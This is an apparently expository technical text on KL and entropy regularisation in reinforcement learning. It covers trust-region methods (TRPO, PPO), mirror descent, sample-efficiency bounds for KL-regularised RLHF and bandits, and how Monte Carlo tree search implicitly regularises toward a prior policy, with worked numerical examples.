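An informative reference can also be wrong. In the three-action example, C becomes more likely than B only when β falls below 0.62. Under an entropy bonus, C is the most likely action at every β, because the bonus never changes the ranking of the actions. An entropy bonus therefore suits a designer who knows nothing about which actions are good, but it is a poor substitute for a reference that excludes most of the bad ones.

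### The previous policy as reference

Trust-region methods address a problem with reusing data. An agent that has collected experience with one policy can estimate the advantage of each action in the states it visited. If it then switches to the actions with the highest estimates, the new policy will visit different states, where the old policy's data may be of little use. The estimates may also be wrong in familiar states.

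Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, showed how to control this error. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy, and ρ_old(s) for the discounted number of times the old policy visits state s. Their method, TRPO, maximises a stand-in for the true return:

L(π) = R(π_old) + Σₛ ρ_old(s) Σₐ π(a|s) A_old(s,a)

Here A_old is the advantage under the old policy. The exact return of π has the same form, but with the number of times that π itself visits each state. L therefore matches the true return for the old policy and for very small changes to it, and becomes less accurate as π moves away. Schulman and colleagues proved that

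R(π) ≥ L(π) − C maxₛ KL( π_old(·|s) ‖ π(·|s) ), where C = 4εγ/(1−γ)²

and ε is the largest absolute advantage.

In one of their proofs, the two policies run side by side. If their action probabilities differ by at most α in every state, measured by *total variation* (half the sum of the absolute differences), a shared source of randomness can make them choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α. They visit the same states until they first disagree, and the chance of disagreeing at each step is at most α. The advantage that the new policy gains in each state is also at most proportional to α. The error is therefore at most proportional to α², which is never larger than the KL divergence.

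The right-hand side of the bound equals R(π_old) when π is the old policy. Any π that raises it must therefore have a higher true return, and an agent that maximises it repeatedly never gets worse. This guarantee requires exact advantages, however, and C is usually very large. In the corridor, with the coin-flipper as the old policy, ε is 0.33 and C is about 119, although the only reward is worth 1. The policy that maximises the bound moves down with a probability of about 50.3%, compared with 50% for the coin-flipper. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a sharper inequality between total variation and KL, which would halve C here, but the probability would still rise only to 50.6%.

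For this reason, Schulman and colleagues replaced the theoretical penalty with a constraint in TRPO. The algorithm maximises L while keeping the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, averaged over the visited states, below a limit δ. With δ = 0.01 nats, an equal change in every cell would take the coin-flipper to about 57%. They used an average because a separate constraint for each state is impractical, and found that the two versions performed similarly. With little tuning, TRPO learned simulated swimming, hopping and walking, and learned to play Atari games from screen images.

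TRPO's updates are no longer guaranteed to improve the policy, but the harm they can do is limited. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derived a bound on the worst possible loss from one constrained step, and this bound depends on δ.

TRPO's divergence runs from the old policy to the new one, so it is the forward KL. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which adapts trust regions to language models, notes that the theoretical bound holds in either direction, because both divergences limit the total variation distance between the two policies. The direction also makes little difference for small updates. For example, the two divergences between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time are 0.0099 and 0.0098 nats.

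### Clipping

TRPO has to solve a constrained optimisation problem at every update, which makes it complicated to implement. Schulman and colleagues designed proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to get similar stability from ordinary gradient steps. One version uses the KL penalty with an adjustable β. The more popular version has no explicit penalty. It uses the ratio w = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s) and maximises, for each sampled action,

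min( wA, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε) A )

where A is the estimated advantage and ε is now a clipping range, typically 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit.

Suppose the old policy took an action with probability 0.5 and its advantage is 1. The objective rises until the new probability reaches 0.6, then stays flat. If the advantage is −1, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.4, then stays flat. If training has mistakenly raised this bad action's probability to 0.7, then w = 1.4, the unclipped value is −1.4 and the clipped value is −1.2. The objective uses the minimum, −1.4, which still changes with w, so the gradient pushes the probability back down.

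On the seven simulated robot tasks, clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best KL penalty scored 0.74. With neither, the score was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. This is good evidence that PPO, which takes many gradient steps on each batch of experience, needs some limit on how much the policy changes. The evidence that clipping works better than a penalty is weaker, because clipping with a different ε scored only 0.70.

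*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) summarises several later studies that cast more doubt on the importance of clipping. Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of PPO's improvement over TRPO to details of the code. Ilyas and colleagues found that other optimisations kept the policy within the trust region, and Hsu and colleagues found that a KL penalty matched or beat clipping outside the usual robot benchmarks. This makes sense because, once a good action's ratio passes 1.2, clipping only stops that sample from pushing the ratio higher. It doesn't pull the policy back, and other samples can still raise the ratio because they affect the same network weights.

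Colletti and Holzinger prove that clipping has the same gradient as a KL-style penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero inside the clipping range. When a sample would push the policy further outside the range, the coefficient becomes −wA, which cancels that sample's gradient. In five robot tasks the two versions learned indistinguishably, as expected if their gradients are identical. But when it isn't zero, the coefficient is negative for good actions and positive for bad ones, while the coefficient in an ordinary KL penalty is always positive. The result describes the clipping rule precisely, but it does not show that clipping limits the total divergence.

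*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) expresses the underlying objective as the expected advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one, and treats clipping as a heuristic replacement for the KL penalty.

### Mirror descent

Optimisation theory has a general method that covers these updates. Ordinary gradient ascent approximates the objective by a straight line at the current point, and takes the step that maximises this approximation minus a penalty on the squared distance moved. *Mirror descent* allows other penalties. The designer chooses a convex function h and penalises the *Bregman divergence*

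D_h(p, q) = h(p) − h(q) − ⟨∇h(q), p − q⟩

which is the gap between h(p) and the value predicted by extending the tangent to h at q. If h is the sum of squares, D_h is the squared distance. If h is the negative entropy, Σ p ln p, its gradient is 1 + ln q. Substituting this gives Σ p ln(p/q), because the two sets of probabilities have the same sum, and so D_h is the KL divergence.

Policy mirror descent maximises Σₐ π(a) q(a) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_old) in each state, where q(a) is the action's Q-value and η is the step size. This is the problem from the one-step derivation, with the old policy as the reference and 1/η in place of β, so its solution is

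π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a) exp( η q(a) )

Neu, Gómez and Jonsson showed in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017) that an exact version of TRPO makes this update. TRPO uses advantages instead of Q-values, but within a state these differ only by a constant, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. TRPO's hard constraint changes only the effective step size. The three also noticed that the update matches an older algorithm with a known guarantee, and concluded that exact TRPO converges to the optimal policy. The 2015 guarantee was weaker, because a policy can keep improving and still settle below the optimum.

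Neu and colleagues classify several other methods the same way. The relative entropy policy search of Peters and colleagues is mirror descent with a divergence between joint distributions over states and actions. TRPO's divergence compares only the action distributions in each state. A3C adds an entropy bonus when it updates the policy. Its exact update would be π_new ∝ exp(ηA_old), which depends on the old policy only through its advantages. Neu and colleagues suspect that A3C might never converge, because its objective changes from one update to the next.

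### Speed and destination

Resetting the reference after every update has a very different long-term effect from keeping it fixed. Suppose the rewards are fixed and each update has coefficient β toward the latest policy. The first update multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β), and the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again. After k updates,

π_k(a) ∝ π_0(a) exp( k r(a)/β )

A single update toward the original with coefficient β/k would produce the same policy. The table shows the three-action example at β = 1.

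| Updates | A | B | C | Nats moved in latest update | Nats from original policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.00000003 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 2.99 |

No update moves the policy more than 0.28 nats, yet after ten updates the agent almost always chooses C, just as it would after one update with β = 0.1. If the original policy were kept as a fixed reference, the agent would stay at (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) however long it trained. A trust region slows learning but, unlike a fixed reference, does not limit how far the policy eventually moves, so a designer who wants an agent to remain close to human behaviour cannot rely on small updates alone.

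In problems with several steps, the Q-values change as the policy improves, so the exponent becomes the sum of all the Q-values estimated so far, divided by β. Summing them also lets errors in the separate estimates partly cancel. Practical algorithms follow the formula only approximately, because they estimate the Q-values from samples and store the policy in a network.

### Both references at once

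An agent can use a fixed reference and a trust region together. In each state, it chooses the probabilities that maximise

Σₐ π(a) q(a) − β KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_old)

Setting the derivative for each action to a constant, as before, gives

q(a) − β ( ln π(a) − ln π_ref(a) ) − (1/η) ( ln π(a) − ln π_old(a) ) = constant

Collecting the ln π(a) terms and multiplying by η produces the update:

ln π_new(a) = ( η q(a) + βη ln π_ref(a) + ln π_old(a) ) / (1 + βη) + constant

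Without the trust region, the agent would move straight to the tilted reference, whose log-probabilities are ln π_ref + q/β up to a constant. The trust region makes the update a weighted average of those log-probabilities and the old policy's, with weight βη/(1+βη) on the tilted reference.

In the three-action example with β = 1 and η = 1, each update closes half of the remaining gap in log-probabilities. C's probability goes from 0.05 to 0.11 and then 0.15 when the agent starts from the reference, and from 0.33 to 0.27 and then 0.24 when it starts from a uniform policy. Both sequences approach 0.21. That endpoint depends on β and the reference, while η affects how fast the agent reaches it.

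In a problem with several steps, the Q-values include the penalty for future divergence from the fixed reference, but the penalty for divergence from the old policy affects only the update, so the agent does not plan around it.

Several familiar methods are special cases:

| Setting | ln π_new, up to a constant | Method |
|---|---|---|
| η → ∞ | ln π_ref + q/β | Full tilting of the reference at each update |
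| η → ∞, uniform reference | q/β | Soft policy iteration, which soft actor-critic approximates |
| β → 0 | ln π_old + ηq | Mirror descent, or exact TRPO |
| Uniform reference, β and η finite | (ηq + ln π_old)/(1 + βη) | Entropy-regularised natural policy gradient |
| β → 0, then η → ∞ | All probability on the best actions | Ordinary policy iteration |

The *natural policy gradient* in the fourth row measures the size of a gradient step by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in the network's weights. PPO with an entropy bonus, which its designers suggest to encourage exploration, resembles this row but uses clipping instead of the KL term. If the designer resets the reference to the old policy before every update, the two penalties merge into one with coefficient β + 1/η. Methods for games also use the two-term update, and every player applies it at the same time.

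### The general theory

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) developed a theory that replaces the penalty β KL(π‖π_ref) with any strongly convex function Ω(π) of the action probabilities in each state. The value of a state is then the maximum over π of Σₐ π(a) Q(s,a) − Ω(π). Entropy and KL penalties give the soft Bellman equations. As *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out, evaluating a given policy with this penalty is the same as evaluating it without one after subtracting Ω(π) from the reward. Standard methods such as repeatedly applying the Bellman equations therefore still work.

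*Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Cen and colleagues, 2021) lists several uses for this freedom. A penalty based on Tsallis entropy encourages exploration but lets the policy give poor actions zero probability. An infinite penalty can forbid dangerous actions in particular states, and a weighted sum of the action probabilities can represent the cost of each action.

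They also combined a general penalty with a trust region and measured how quickly the agent learns. With exact Q-values, the number of updates needed to reach a given error grows as

(1 + βη) / ( βη(1−γ) ) × ln(1/error)

With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the first factor is 1,100 at η = 1, 200 at η = 10 and 100 for an unlimited step. Raising η above 1/β therefore reduces the number of updates by at most half, so a moderate trust region can protect against uncertain Q-values with relatively few extra updates. As β approaches zero, the formula grows without limit because this fast rate depends on the fixed penalty.

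In practice, an agent rarely has exact Q-values. Zhan and colleagues show that the same rate holds with inaccurate Q-values until the error reaches a floor that depends on the inaccuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates*, prove that the agent doesn't need to evaluate each policy fully before improving it. In problems with finitely many states and actions, one adjustment of the Q-values per policy update is enough for the error to shrink by a constant factor each time, at any fixed step size. This result assumes that the adjustment uses the true next-state probabilities. With sampled experience, they prove a slower rate for suitable step sizes.

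Continuous actions, such as the force applied by a motor, are harder because a policy can concentrate on an ever narrower range of them, so its divergence from a uniform reference has no upper limit. With n discrete actions, that divergence is at most ln n. Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Mirror Descent Actor-Critic Methods for Entropy Regularised MDPs in General Spaces*, found that one critic adjustment per policy update may not be enough to keep the divergence bounded. They proved that the method remains stable if the number of adjustments per policy update grows logarithmically with the number of policy updates so far. The proof assumes that the critic is linear in a fixed set of features and can represent the true Q-values.

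### How the two penalties interact in practice

Neu and colleagues compared several of these methods on a small grid. The grid had rewards of 5, 50 and 200, with the larger rewards further from the start, and the agent had to learn the effects of its moves as it explored. No method reached even the reward of 50 when regularisation was very strong, and all of them settled on that reward rather than 200 when it was very weak. At intermediate strengths, the methods with a moving reference or a shrinking entropy coefficient sometimes found the largest reward. The method with a fixed uniform reference and a fixed coefficient never learned the optimal policy.

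Neu and colleagues conclude that fixing both is a bad choice. Their conclusion is reasonable when the designer wants the highest reward and uses randomness only to find it, since a penalty strong enough to sustain exploration also keeps the final policy random. It doesn't apply when the designer wants the final policy to stay near the reference. Although Neu and colleagues had concerns about whether the A3C-style update converges, it performed about as well as a corrected version with a convergence guarantee.

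A much larger study, *On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent* (2025), varied the two coefficients independently in more than 500,000 training runs. It used four small tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm, and trained each agent for a million steps. The main experiments combined an entropy bonus, with coefficient β, and a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy, with coefficient 1/η.

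The two penalties could partly replace each other. On a chart of average performance for every pair of coefficients, the good settings formed an L shape. When one coefficient was small enough, performance depended mostly on the other, but the agent needed at least one of them to solve all the tasks. This overlap is consistent with the distinction between speed and destination, because the fixed reference in these experiments was uniform and training was short. A slow-moving policy that starts random also stays random for a while, so either penalty can keep the agent exploring long enough to find a solution. The results give no reason to think that a trust region could replace a penalty toward a human or pretrained model.

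Only about 7% of the coefficient pairs succeeded with the usual combination of entropy and KL, averaged over success thresholds from 90% to 100% of the maximum score. Replacing KL with a divergence based on the largest action probability raised this to 14%, and the worst combination of penalties almost never succeeded. In theory, convergence is faster when the fixed penalty and the trust region use the same convex function, but matching them did not consistently make tuning easier in these experiments.

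Reducing the trust-region coefficient to zero during training usually made results worse. Among the best 1% of settings for entropy and KL, average scores were between 0.94 and 0.99 with a constant coefficient and between 0.48 and 0.97 with a declining one, depending on how the entropy coefficient was handled. Tomar and colleagues had earlier found that a declining trust-region coefficient helped, but they did not use an entropy bonus. A plausible reason for the worse results is that updates grow larger as the trust-region coefficient falls, so errors in the estimated Q-values affect the policy more late in training.

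The study also rescaled the pole-balancing rewards so that the maximum return ranged from 5 to 1,000. The smallest coefficients that allowed successful learning rose roughly in proportion to the maximum return. This is expected, since only the size of the coefficients relative to the rewards matters. When designers move to a task with a different reward scale, they can start by scaling the coefficient in the same proportion.

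## Does the penalty make learning more efficient?

A penalty for moving away from the agent's previous policy averages the agent's value estimates, so noise in them partly cancels. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy makes errors in the estimates less harmful. Either effect can reduce the experience an agent needs. However, the results for a fixed reference measure success by return minus the penalty, which is often an easier target than return alone.

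### Averaging past estimates

Repeated mirror descent updates add up the agent's successive Q-value estimates qⱼ in the exponent. Starting from a uniform policy, with penalty coefficient 1/η, k updates give

π_k(a|s) ∝ exp( η Σⱼ qⱼ(s,a) ) = exp( ηk q̄(s,a) )

where q̄ is the average of all k estimates. An agent without the penalty would pick the action with the highest latest estimate and ignore the earlier ones. If every estimate equals the true value plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

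Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, turned this observation into a bound for value iteration, the method of repeatedly applying the Bellman equations. Let εⱼ be the error the agent makes in applying the equations at update j. Then

max |Q* − Q^π_k| ≤ ( 2/(1−γ) ) max | (1/k) Σⱼ εⱼ | + c/k

where the maxima run over states and actions, and c does not depend on k. The classical bound without a penalty is 2γ/(1−γ)² times the largest single error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and no error exceeds 0.01. The classical bound then allows a loss of 198, which is useless because no return can exceed 100. The first term of the new bound is at most 2, and smaller if the errors partly cancel.

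The bound assumes that the agent computes each new policy exactly, and it guarantees cancellation only when the errors differ from one update to the next. Averaging does not help when a network always overrates the same kind of state. Averaging also slows learning, because early estimates describe poor policies and stay in the average. The term c/k shrinks much more slowly than the γᵏ of ordinary value iteration.

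Adding an entropy bonus with coefficient β gives older estimates less weight. Each estimate counts 1/(1+βη) times as much as the next one, or about 0.91 times at β = 0.1 and η = 1. With these values, early estimates soon have little effect, but independent noise falls only to about 22% of its level in a single estimate, however long the agent trains.

Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (*KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, 2022) worked out how many samples this combined method, *mirror descent value iteration*, needs. They assume finitely many states and actions and a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The method finds a policy within ε of the best using about H³/ε² samples per state–action pair, where H = 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better on the hardest problems. Plain Q-learning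 needs about H⁴/ε² samples even to estimate the Q-values to within ε, which is 100 times as many at γ = 0.99. Earlier methods that also avoid building a model of the environment needed variance-reduction techniques to match the H³ rate.

In the proof, both coefficients shrink to zero at a fixed ratio, so each policy takes the action with the highest weighted sum of past estimates. The gain therefore comes from averaging, not random behaviour. The result holds only for small target errors. At γ = 0.99, ε must be at most 0.01 for the final policy, or 0.1 if the agent stores all its policies and plays them in reverse order. Kozuno and colleagues don't know whether the method itself has this limitation. The rate is still 1/ε², so averaging lets a simple algorithm reach the limit for ordinary reinforcement learning but doesn't lower that limit.

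### Cancellation in neural networks

An agent that uses neural networks cannot easily add up all its past Q-functions, because the sum of many networks is not a single network of the same size. TRPO and PPO approximate the updated policy with gradient steps, which introduces new errors. Munchausen DQN, a strong Atari algorithm that Kozuno and colleagues connect to their theory, adds a multiple of the chosen action's log-probability to the reward, so that one network represents the running sum.

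Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025), in *StaQ*, took the more direct approach of storing the last M Q-networks and computing the policy from their weighted sum. They proved that, for a large enough M, the truncation alone does not stop the agent from reaching the optimal policy. The averaging is then almost as good as with the full sum, with a difference that shrinks exponentially with M. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, performance improved as M grew and then levelled off near that of the full sum, which they could run for up to five million steps. Storing more networks hardly affected the running time, because a graphics processor evaluates them in parallel. The method works only for discrete actions.

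The improvement with M is what we would expect if errors cancel, but the evidence is indirect because a longer memory also makes the policy change more slowly, which can itself stabilise training. Davey and colleagues also point out a conflict with the analysis of Zhan and colleagues, in which inaccurate Q-values do the least harm when there is no trust region. The conflict probably arises because Zhan and colleagues bound the size of each error separately, which doesn't account for cancellation between errors.

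If some estimates are noisier than others, weighting them equally is inefficient. *Geometric Value Iteration* (Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara, 2021) raises the penalty coefficient when the agent's errors are large. Each estimate's weight in the average is proportional to the step size at that update, and a larger penalty makes the step smaller, so estimates with large errors get less weight.

### Why a fixed reference makes errors cheaper

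Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly between two actions whose true rewards differ by Δ, and noisy data lead the agent to estimate that the worse action is better by Δ. Without a penalty, the agent always takes the worse action and loses Δ. With a penalty, it takes the worse action more often than the better one, but not always, and the shortfall identity gives its loss of penalised reward as Δ tanh(Δ/2β).

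| True difference Δ | Loss without penalty | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.046 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.0046 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |

When Δ is well below β, the loss is about Δ²/(2β), so a mistake one-tenth the size causes one-hundredth of the loss. When Δ is well above β, the loss is almost Δ and the penalty makes hardly any difference.

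The same thing happens with more actions. If the agent's reward estimates have small errors e(a), its loss is approximately the variance of e under the optimal policy, divided by 2β. An error shared by all actions has no effect. Without a penalty, expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, so a small change in the estimates can switch the best policy from one action to another. The KL term curves the objective, so small errors move its maximum only slightly, and the objective is nearly flat around that maximum.

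The penalty can reduce how much data the agent needs. Telling apart two noisy rewards that differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. To lose at most ε, an agent without the penalty has to detect differences of about ε, which takes about 1/ε² samples. A penalised agent can overlook differences up to √(2βε), so it needs only about 1/(2βε) samples. For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1, that is about 5,000 samples instead of a million.

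Theorists also measure *regret*, the total shortfall over all rounds of learning. If the shortfall in round t is about 1/√t, regret after T rounds is about 2√T, but if the shortfall is about 1/t, regret is about ln T. After a million rounds, these come to about 2,000 and 14.

### What the guarantees assume

The first results of this kind for language-model-like problems required a very informative reference. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, studied *contextual bandits*, where the agent sees a situation, such as a prompt, and makes a single decision. Their agent first samples from the reference and fits a reward model, then samples from the tilted policy and refits the model on all the data. It needs on the order of

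max( D²/β², 1/(βε) ) × ln N

samples, where N measures the number of reward functions the agent considers possible. The coverage coefficient D² limits how large a reward error can be on any one action, relative to the average squared error on the reference's own actions. If two candidate reward functions differ only on an action that the reference takes once in a million times, D² is at least a million. At β = 0.1 the first term is then at least 100 million. Zhao and colleagues also proved that the 1/(βε) rate is the best possible for small ε.

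Three months later, some of the same researchers removed the coverage condition. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) add a bonus to the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions, so the agent tries them even if they are rare under the reference policy. Regret grows with ln T times the *eluder dimension*, divided by β. The eluder dimension roughly counts how often new data can contradict a reward model that fits all earlier data. They also extended the result to problems with several steps. The result still assumes *realisability*, meaning that the true reward function is among the candidates.

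Hong and colleagues dropped the realisability assumption in 2026 and derived regret bounds with an extra term for the mismatch. Because the loss is quadratic in the reward error, an error of up to ζ that no amount of data can remove may add about ζ²/(2β) to the regret in every round. Over many rounds, this outweighs any logarithmic term. Their algorithm must be given the size of the mismatch in advance, and their theorem for several steps assumes some of the required statistical conditions.

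The upper and lower bounds on regret nearly match in the simplest case, a choice among K actions with no context. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyse an agent that averages each action's past rewards, adds a bonus that shrinks with the number of tries, and tilts the reference by the total. Its regret is at most on the order of K(ln T)²/β, and no algorithm can beat K(ln T)/β. But when β is below about √(K/T), the regret is on the order of √(KT), just as without a penalty. For ten actions and a million rounds, that threshold is about 0.003, which is higher than the value of 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues call common for language models.

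For problems with several steps and a simulator, Liu proved in November 2026 that the agent needs about

K H³ / ( ε max(ε, β) )

samples in total, where K is now the number of state–action pairs. The matching lower bound holds for sufficiently small ε, and applies even to an agent that chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. Previous bounds with a 1/ε rate grew as H⁵. Liu's improvement comes from tracking how errors at successive states are related, instead of adding up the worst case at every step.

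Most of the dependence on H comes from transitions that the agent repeats, because the same estimation error counts each time. The loss grew roughly as H³ in simulations with loops, but roughly as H² when Liu replaced each loop with a chain of distinct states. Concentrating samples on the transitions that matter most reduced the loss by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 in three test problems, although a real agent would first have to estimate which transitions those are. Liu's analysis assumes known rewards and leaves out exploration, since the simulator lets the agent sample any action in any state.

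### An easier target

All these fast rates are for regret measured against the best *penalised* policy. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, that policy earns an average reward of 0.81 at β = 1, while always choosing C earns 2. Over a million rounds, an agent with no penalised regret would still earn about 1.19 million less reward than one that always chose C. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic regret on the penalised objective need not mean low ordinary regret.

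A large β can make learning unnecessary. At β = 10, an agent that copies the reference falls short of the optimum by only 0.017 per round in penalised reward, although it falls short by 1.65 in ordinary reward. Liu proves more generally that the reference's shortfall in penalised reward is at most H³/(8β).

Reducing β brings the two objectives closer together but removes the fast rate. Under Liu's formula, a target error of 0.01 takes a hundredth of the usual number of samples at β = 1, a tenth at β = 0.1, and the full number at β = 0.01 or below. The fast regime begins at around H³/β² samples per state–action pair, ignoring constants. For γ = 0.99, that is a million samples at β = 1 and 100 million at β = 0.1.

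A designer who wants the ordinary optimum therefore cannot avoid the 1/ε² limit by using a fixed reference. With a uniform reference and n actions per state, the penalised optimum can fall short of the ordinary one by up to βH ln n. Keeping that gap below ε requires β to be about ε/(H ln n), which is smaller than ε, so the slow rate applies. The fast rate helps when the designer wants to optimise the penalised objective itself, for instance because the reference contains information that the reward leaves out.

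### Coverage and computation

An agent that learns by generating text has no simulator to supply good answers on request. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish the number of answers the agent submits for a reward from the number it has to sample. Rewards may require human judges or slow proof checkers, while sampling requires only computation.

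The coverage coefficient here is the largest ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts x and answers y. It indicates roughly how many draws from the base model are needed to find a good answer by chance. Tilting cannot raise any answer's probability by more than a factor of exp(R/β), where R is the highest possible reward, so a strong penalty keeps the coefficient low. With R = 1, the limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

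An agent that only samples from its current model and learns from the results may need as many rewards as the coverage coefficient. Adding an exploration bonus can avoid this. One such method, XPO, needs about d²/ε² rewards whatever the base model covers, where d is the number of features that training can adjust, but nobody knows how to compute its updates efficiently. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that accesses the model through sampling must draw a number of samples at least proportional to the coverage coefficient. Without good coverage, an agent can therefore still learn from few rewards, but it may need an impractical amount of computation.

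They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that runs in time polynomial in the coverage coefficient. The number of rewards it requires does not depend on that coefficient. It samples many answers from the base model and uses extra computation to select informative ones before requesting rewards. They prove that algorithms which explore only with the policies they train cannot match this in polynomial time. The results apply to models whose log-probabilities, relative to the base model, are linear in a fixed set of features, as when training changes only a network's last layer. It is not known whether the results also hold when training changes the whole network.

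Coverage of whole answers is a demanding requirement. A base model that picks the right token 90% of the time produces a particular 100-token answer about once in 38,000 attempts. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, an agent that explores token by token can rely on the coverage of single tokens instead. In this example, the 1-in-38,000 chance for the whole answer compares with about 1 in 1.1 for each token.

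The efficiency often credited to the penalty could also come from the base model. Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that large language models improve substantially with tens of thousands of samples or a few thousand training steps, and they credit KL-regularised learning with this efficiency. Starting from a base model that already produces good answers fairly often would make learning about as efficient. Separating the two explanations would require training the same base model with and without the penalty.

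## How does tree search plan toward a reference policy?

Programs that play chess and Go usually look ahead from the current position before choosing a move. Many use *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), guided by a network that predicts which moves are likely to be good. The way MCTS divides its simulations among the moves approximately maximises expected value minus a KL penalty toward the network's policy, even though the algorithm has no explicit KL term.

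### One search, step by step

The search grows a tree of positions from the current one. For each position it adds, a neural network supplies a value estimate and a probability for every legal move. These probabilities are the prior, which plays the role of π_ref. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, made this version standard. It repeats three steps, and each repetition is a *simulation* or *playout*:

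1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the search moves down the tree. In each position it takes the action with the highest score, Q(a) + c π_ref(a) √N / (1 + n(a)). Here Q(a) is the average value of earlier simulations that took action a, n(a) is the number of those simulations, N is the total for all actions in that position, and c is a constant that papers call c_puct.
2. *Expansion.* When the search reaches a position outside the tree, it adds the position and asks the network for a value and a prior.
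3. *Backup.* The search passes the value back up the path and updates Q and n for every action on it. In a two-player game the sign flips at each level, since a good position for one player is bad for the other.

After the last simulation, the program plays the most visited action or samples one in proportion to the visit counts. The search's policy gives each action a probability equal to its share of the visits.

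We can trace this at a single position with the three actions A, B and C from earlier, which have values of 0, 1 and 2 and prior probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose c is 2, every visit to an action returns its true value, and untried actions are valued at 0.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Action taken | Visits to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (highest prior breaks the tie) | 1, 0, 0 |
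| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.14 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.43 | 0.17 | B | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.20 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 1.04 | 1.28 | 0.22 | B | 2, 4, 0 |
| 7 | 1.14 | 1.24 | 0.24 | B | 2, 5, 0 |
| 8 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 0.26 | A | 3, 5, 0 |

The search starts with A because of its prior, finds that B is better, and returns to A once the bonus for neglected actions has grown enough. C has the highest value, but its prior is so low that the search does not try it until after more than 110 simulations.

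This delay depends heavily on the value the search assumes for untried actions. Jacob and colleagues note that papers often leave this choice undocumented, and that some programs assume a loss while others use the position's running average. Their own search uses the plain average over the actions tried so far. In the example, that rule would make the first visit to C happen earlier, at about the 37th simulation.

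### What the visits maximise

AlphaZero's designers seem to have found the selection rule by experiment. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, later showed what it optimises. They write the visit shares as

π̂(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (K + N)

where K is the number of actions and the extra visit per action avoids division by zero. The selection score then becomes

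Q(a) + β_N π_ref(a) / π̂(a), where β_N = c √N / (K + N)

Now consider the policy that maximises

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − β_N KL( π_ref ‖ π )

The derivative of this objective with respect to π(a) is Q(a) + β_N π_ref(a)/π(a), which is the selection score with π in place of π̂. Each simulation therefore goes to the action whose extra visit would raise the objective fastest. All the scores are equal at the maximum, and the visits move toward the proportions that make them equal.

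Grill and colleagues also proved that the search always selects an action whose visit share is no higher than its optimal probability. If the optimum stays fixed during the search, no visit share ends up further from it than (K − 1)/(K + N), where K is the number of actions and N the number of simulations. This bound is about 2 percentage points with three actions and 100 simulations, but 36 with 30 legal chess moves and 50 simulations, so visit shares can be far from the optimum in short searches. In a real search, the optimum also moves as the Q-values change.

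The coefficient β_N falls as simulations accumulate, in the example from 0.49 after 10 simulations to 0.19 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. A longer search relies more on its own values and less on the prior. To stay equally close to the prior while searching 100 times longer, the program needs a c about ten times as large.

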